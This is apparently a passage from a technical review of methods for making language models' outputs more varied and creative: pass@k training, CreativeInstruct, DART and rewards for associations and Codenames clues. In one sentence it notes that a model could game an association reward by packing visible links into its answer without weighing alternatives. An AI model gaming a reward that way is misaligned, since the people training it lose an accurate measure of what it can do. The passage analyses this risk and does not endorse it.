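Training for pass@k could preserve the rare strategy if the training set contains a problem that only this strategy can solve. If the model also uses the strategy 10% of the time on that problem, the problem has a weight of 2.92, which is 27 times the weight of the first problem.

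Training can raise pass@k while lowering the success rate on a single attempt. Suppose an update raises a model's success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 7% and lowers it on an easy one from 70% to 65%. The average pass@4 rises from 58.9% to 61.8%, while the average success rate on one attempt falls from 37.5% to 36%.

Like ordinary RLVR, this reward can't help with problems that no sampled attempt solves, although its formula gives them the highest weight. Because the reward depends on a group of attempts, a model can earn it by making its attempts differ, even if each trace considers only one approach.

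### Rewarding variety as well as quality

Open-ended tasks have no correct answer to count, so training has to reward variety in another way. Rewarding variety alone would favour nonsense, so developers combine it with a measure of quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with special tokens that select different modes of answering. *PRISM* (2026) similarly adds a sampling control that brings out several kinds of correct solution. In mathematics and code, this control preserved diversity during reinforcement learning and avoided a collapse that occurred when training began from a model prepared by ordinary imitation. Both methods mainly make separate answers differ from one another.

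Imitation can also add variety. In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) relied on base models writing more varied text than finished ones. A program wrote responses to 4,000 writing prompts by switching between a base model and its finished version. Generally, the base model chose the next word when that word was uncertain, and the finished model chose it otherwise. They put markers around the base model's passages and trained finished models on the responses. After training, a single model inserts the markers itself, so there is no need to run two.

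The comparison for Llama-3.1-8B also included CrPO, an earlier method that uses preference training to favour novelty, diversity and surprise. Language models scored relevance from 1 to 5, and a model trained on human preferences scored writing quality from 1 to 10.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Embedding diversity | Vendi score | Relevance | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finished model | 0.309 | 2.9 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
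| CrPO | 0.350 | 3.9 | 3.09 | 6.09 |
| CreativeInstruct | 0.458 | 4.7 | 3.39 | 6.65 |

Both methods made stories more varied and improved the writing score, but the stories followed the prompt less closely. Relevance to the prompt fell in all five models that Sahu and colleagues trained. People rated the new stories as more creative than the ordinary models' stories in 70.3% of comparisons.

Greater variety may also help later training. When Sahu and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, starting from the CreativeInstruct version gave scores about 4 points higher on AMC and 5 on MATH than starting from the ordinary one. This could be because more varied attempts give reinforcement learning more successes to learn from. But the extra imitation training may have changed the model in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

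### Replacing a step in a failed solution

In mathematics, a program can keep variety useful by discarding solutions with wrong answers. Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, developed a method called DART that starts from a failed solution and changes one step. It works as follows:

1. The model solves the problem by greedy decoding. If the answer is wrong, the model divides its solution into steps.
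2. A program picks steps where the model was uncertain, giving preference to early ones.
3. The model sees a chosen step and writes a replacement based on a fundamentally different strategy. It also sees any earlier replacements for that step, so that it can avoid repeating them.
4. The program discards everything after the chosen step, and the model completes the solution from the replacement.

The score for choosing step j is

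u_j = −(1/j) Σ_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i of that step. Unlikely tokens raise the score, and dividing by j favours early steps, where a change can redirect more of the solution. On 125 problems where the order mattered, the first correct solution came at an average position just under 4 with this score and nearly 7 with random selection.

Aichberger and colleagues tested DART with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500. The main baseline replaced the same steps using ordinary sampling, without asking for a different strategy, and completed the same number of solutions. At the largest budget, DART covered 394 problems and the baseline 372. Both totals include the 224 problems that greedy decoding solved, so DART recovered 170 problems that greedy decoding missed, and the baseline recovered 148.

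More than half of this advantage depended on showing the model the correct answer while it wrote replacements, with instructions not to reveal it. Without the answer, DART recovered 155 or 158 problems, depending on whether the model first wrote a note about which strategy to try, which is 7 or 10 more than the baseline. A gain this small, on one small model, is weak evidence that asking for a different strategy beats ordinary sampling. The full method needs answers that a user wouldn't have.

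DART solved some problems that ordinary sampling had failed to solve in 1,024 complete attempts. Changing one step led to a solution in those cases, though the hint may have helped here too. The program checks only final answers, so some accepted solutions may contain bad reasoning.

Aichberger and colleagues compared the computation required on 6,200 harder problems, with up to eight completed solutions for each. DART solved 48% of them, compared with 35% for eight independent attempts. It used 39% more computation per problem attempted, but about the same amount per problem solved. The computation estimate excludes dividing solutions into steps. The independent attempts again had no access to the answers.

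They then trained the same model on the solutions. DART's solutions gave the best result in five of six evaluations. The largest improvement over ordinary sampling was on AIME 2024 and 2025, where the model trained on DART's solutions solved 28.1% of problems either greedily or within 32 sampled attempts, compared with 23.1% for the model trained on ordinary samples. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and each method had only one training run.

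DART uses alternatives to find better training data, but that data contained only the finished solutions, without the failed steps or the notes about strategy. A model trained this way can learn to take a less common route, although the data has no examples of comparing routes or abandoning one.

### Rewarding creative association

Two experiments come closer to rewarding a search for ideas within one response. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) used language models to grade each response on the links it made between concepts. The grades covered how unusual and numerous the links were, how many subjects they spanned and how fully the response developed them. Training took about two and a half hours per model on eight H100 GPUs.

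Storytelling scores improved by 9.8% to 13.4% compared with the same models before training. In programming, where tests checked the results, changes ranged from a 1.5% loss to an 8.3% gain. A language model also judged the stories, so the programming result is better evidence that training did more than fit the models' output to the graders' taste. A sample of the creativity grades correlated well with human ratings, at 0.78. But the reward still favours visible associations, so a model could get a higher reward by putting many of them into its final text without having weighed any alternatives.

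Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, avoided grading creativity by training models on the word game Codenames. One player sees a set of target words and a set of words to avoid, and gives a one-word clue that links as many targets as possible. For example, "platform" could link chair, altar and stage. In training, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed which words each clue meant, and the reward was

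R = (share of targets guessed) − (share of words to avoid guessed) − (share of guesses not on the board)

Suppose there are four words of each kind. A safe clue that leads to one target earns 0.25, and one that leads to three earns 0.75. If the guesser finds two targets but also picks a word to avoid, the reward falls to 0.25. The model does best by finding a clue that connects several targets and checking it against the other words. The first association it produces will often connect too few targets or also suggest a word to avoid.

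Deshpande and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on clues and guesses, then tested them on ten creativity benchmarks and four reasoning benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly on eight of the ten creativity benchmarks but became slightly worse at reasoning. The models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters improved at reasoning but became less creative.

The game is more open-ended than mathematics, since many clues can work, and its reward doesn't require anyone to judge originality. The 8-billion-parameter model's gains would directly support the hypothesis if they came from comparing more associations before answering. But the model could instead have become better at producing a good clue immediately, and it would receive the same reward because the reward depends only on the guesses. Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark scores can't distinguish these explanations. Counting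 the candidate clues in traces from before and after training would help distinguish them, as would testing whether the gains remain with thinking mode off.
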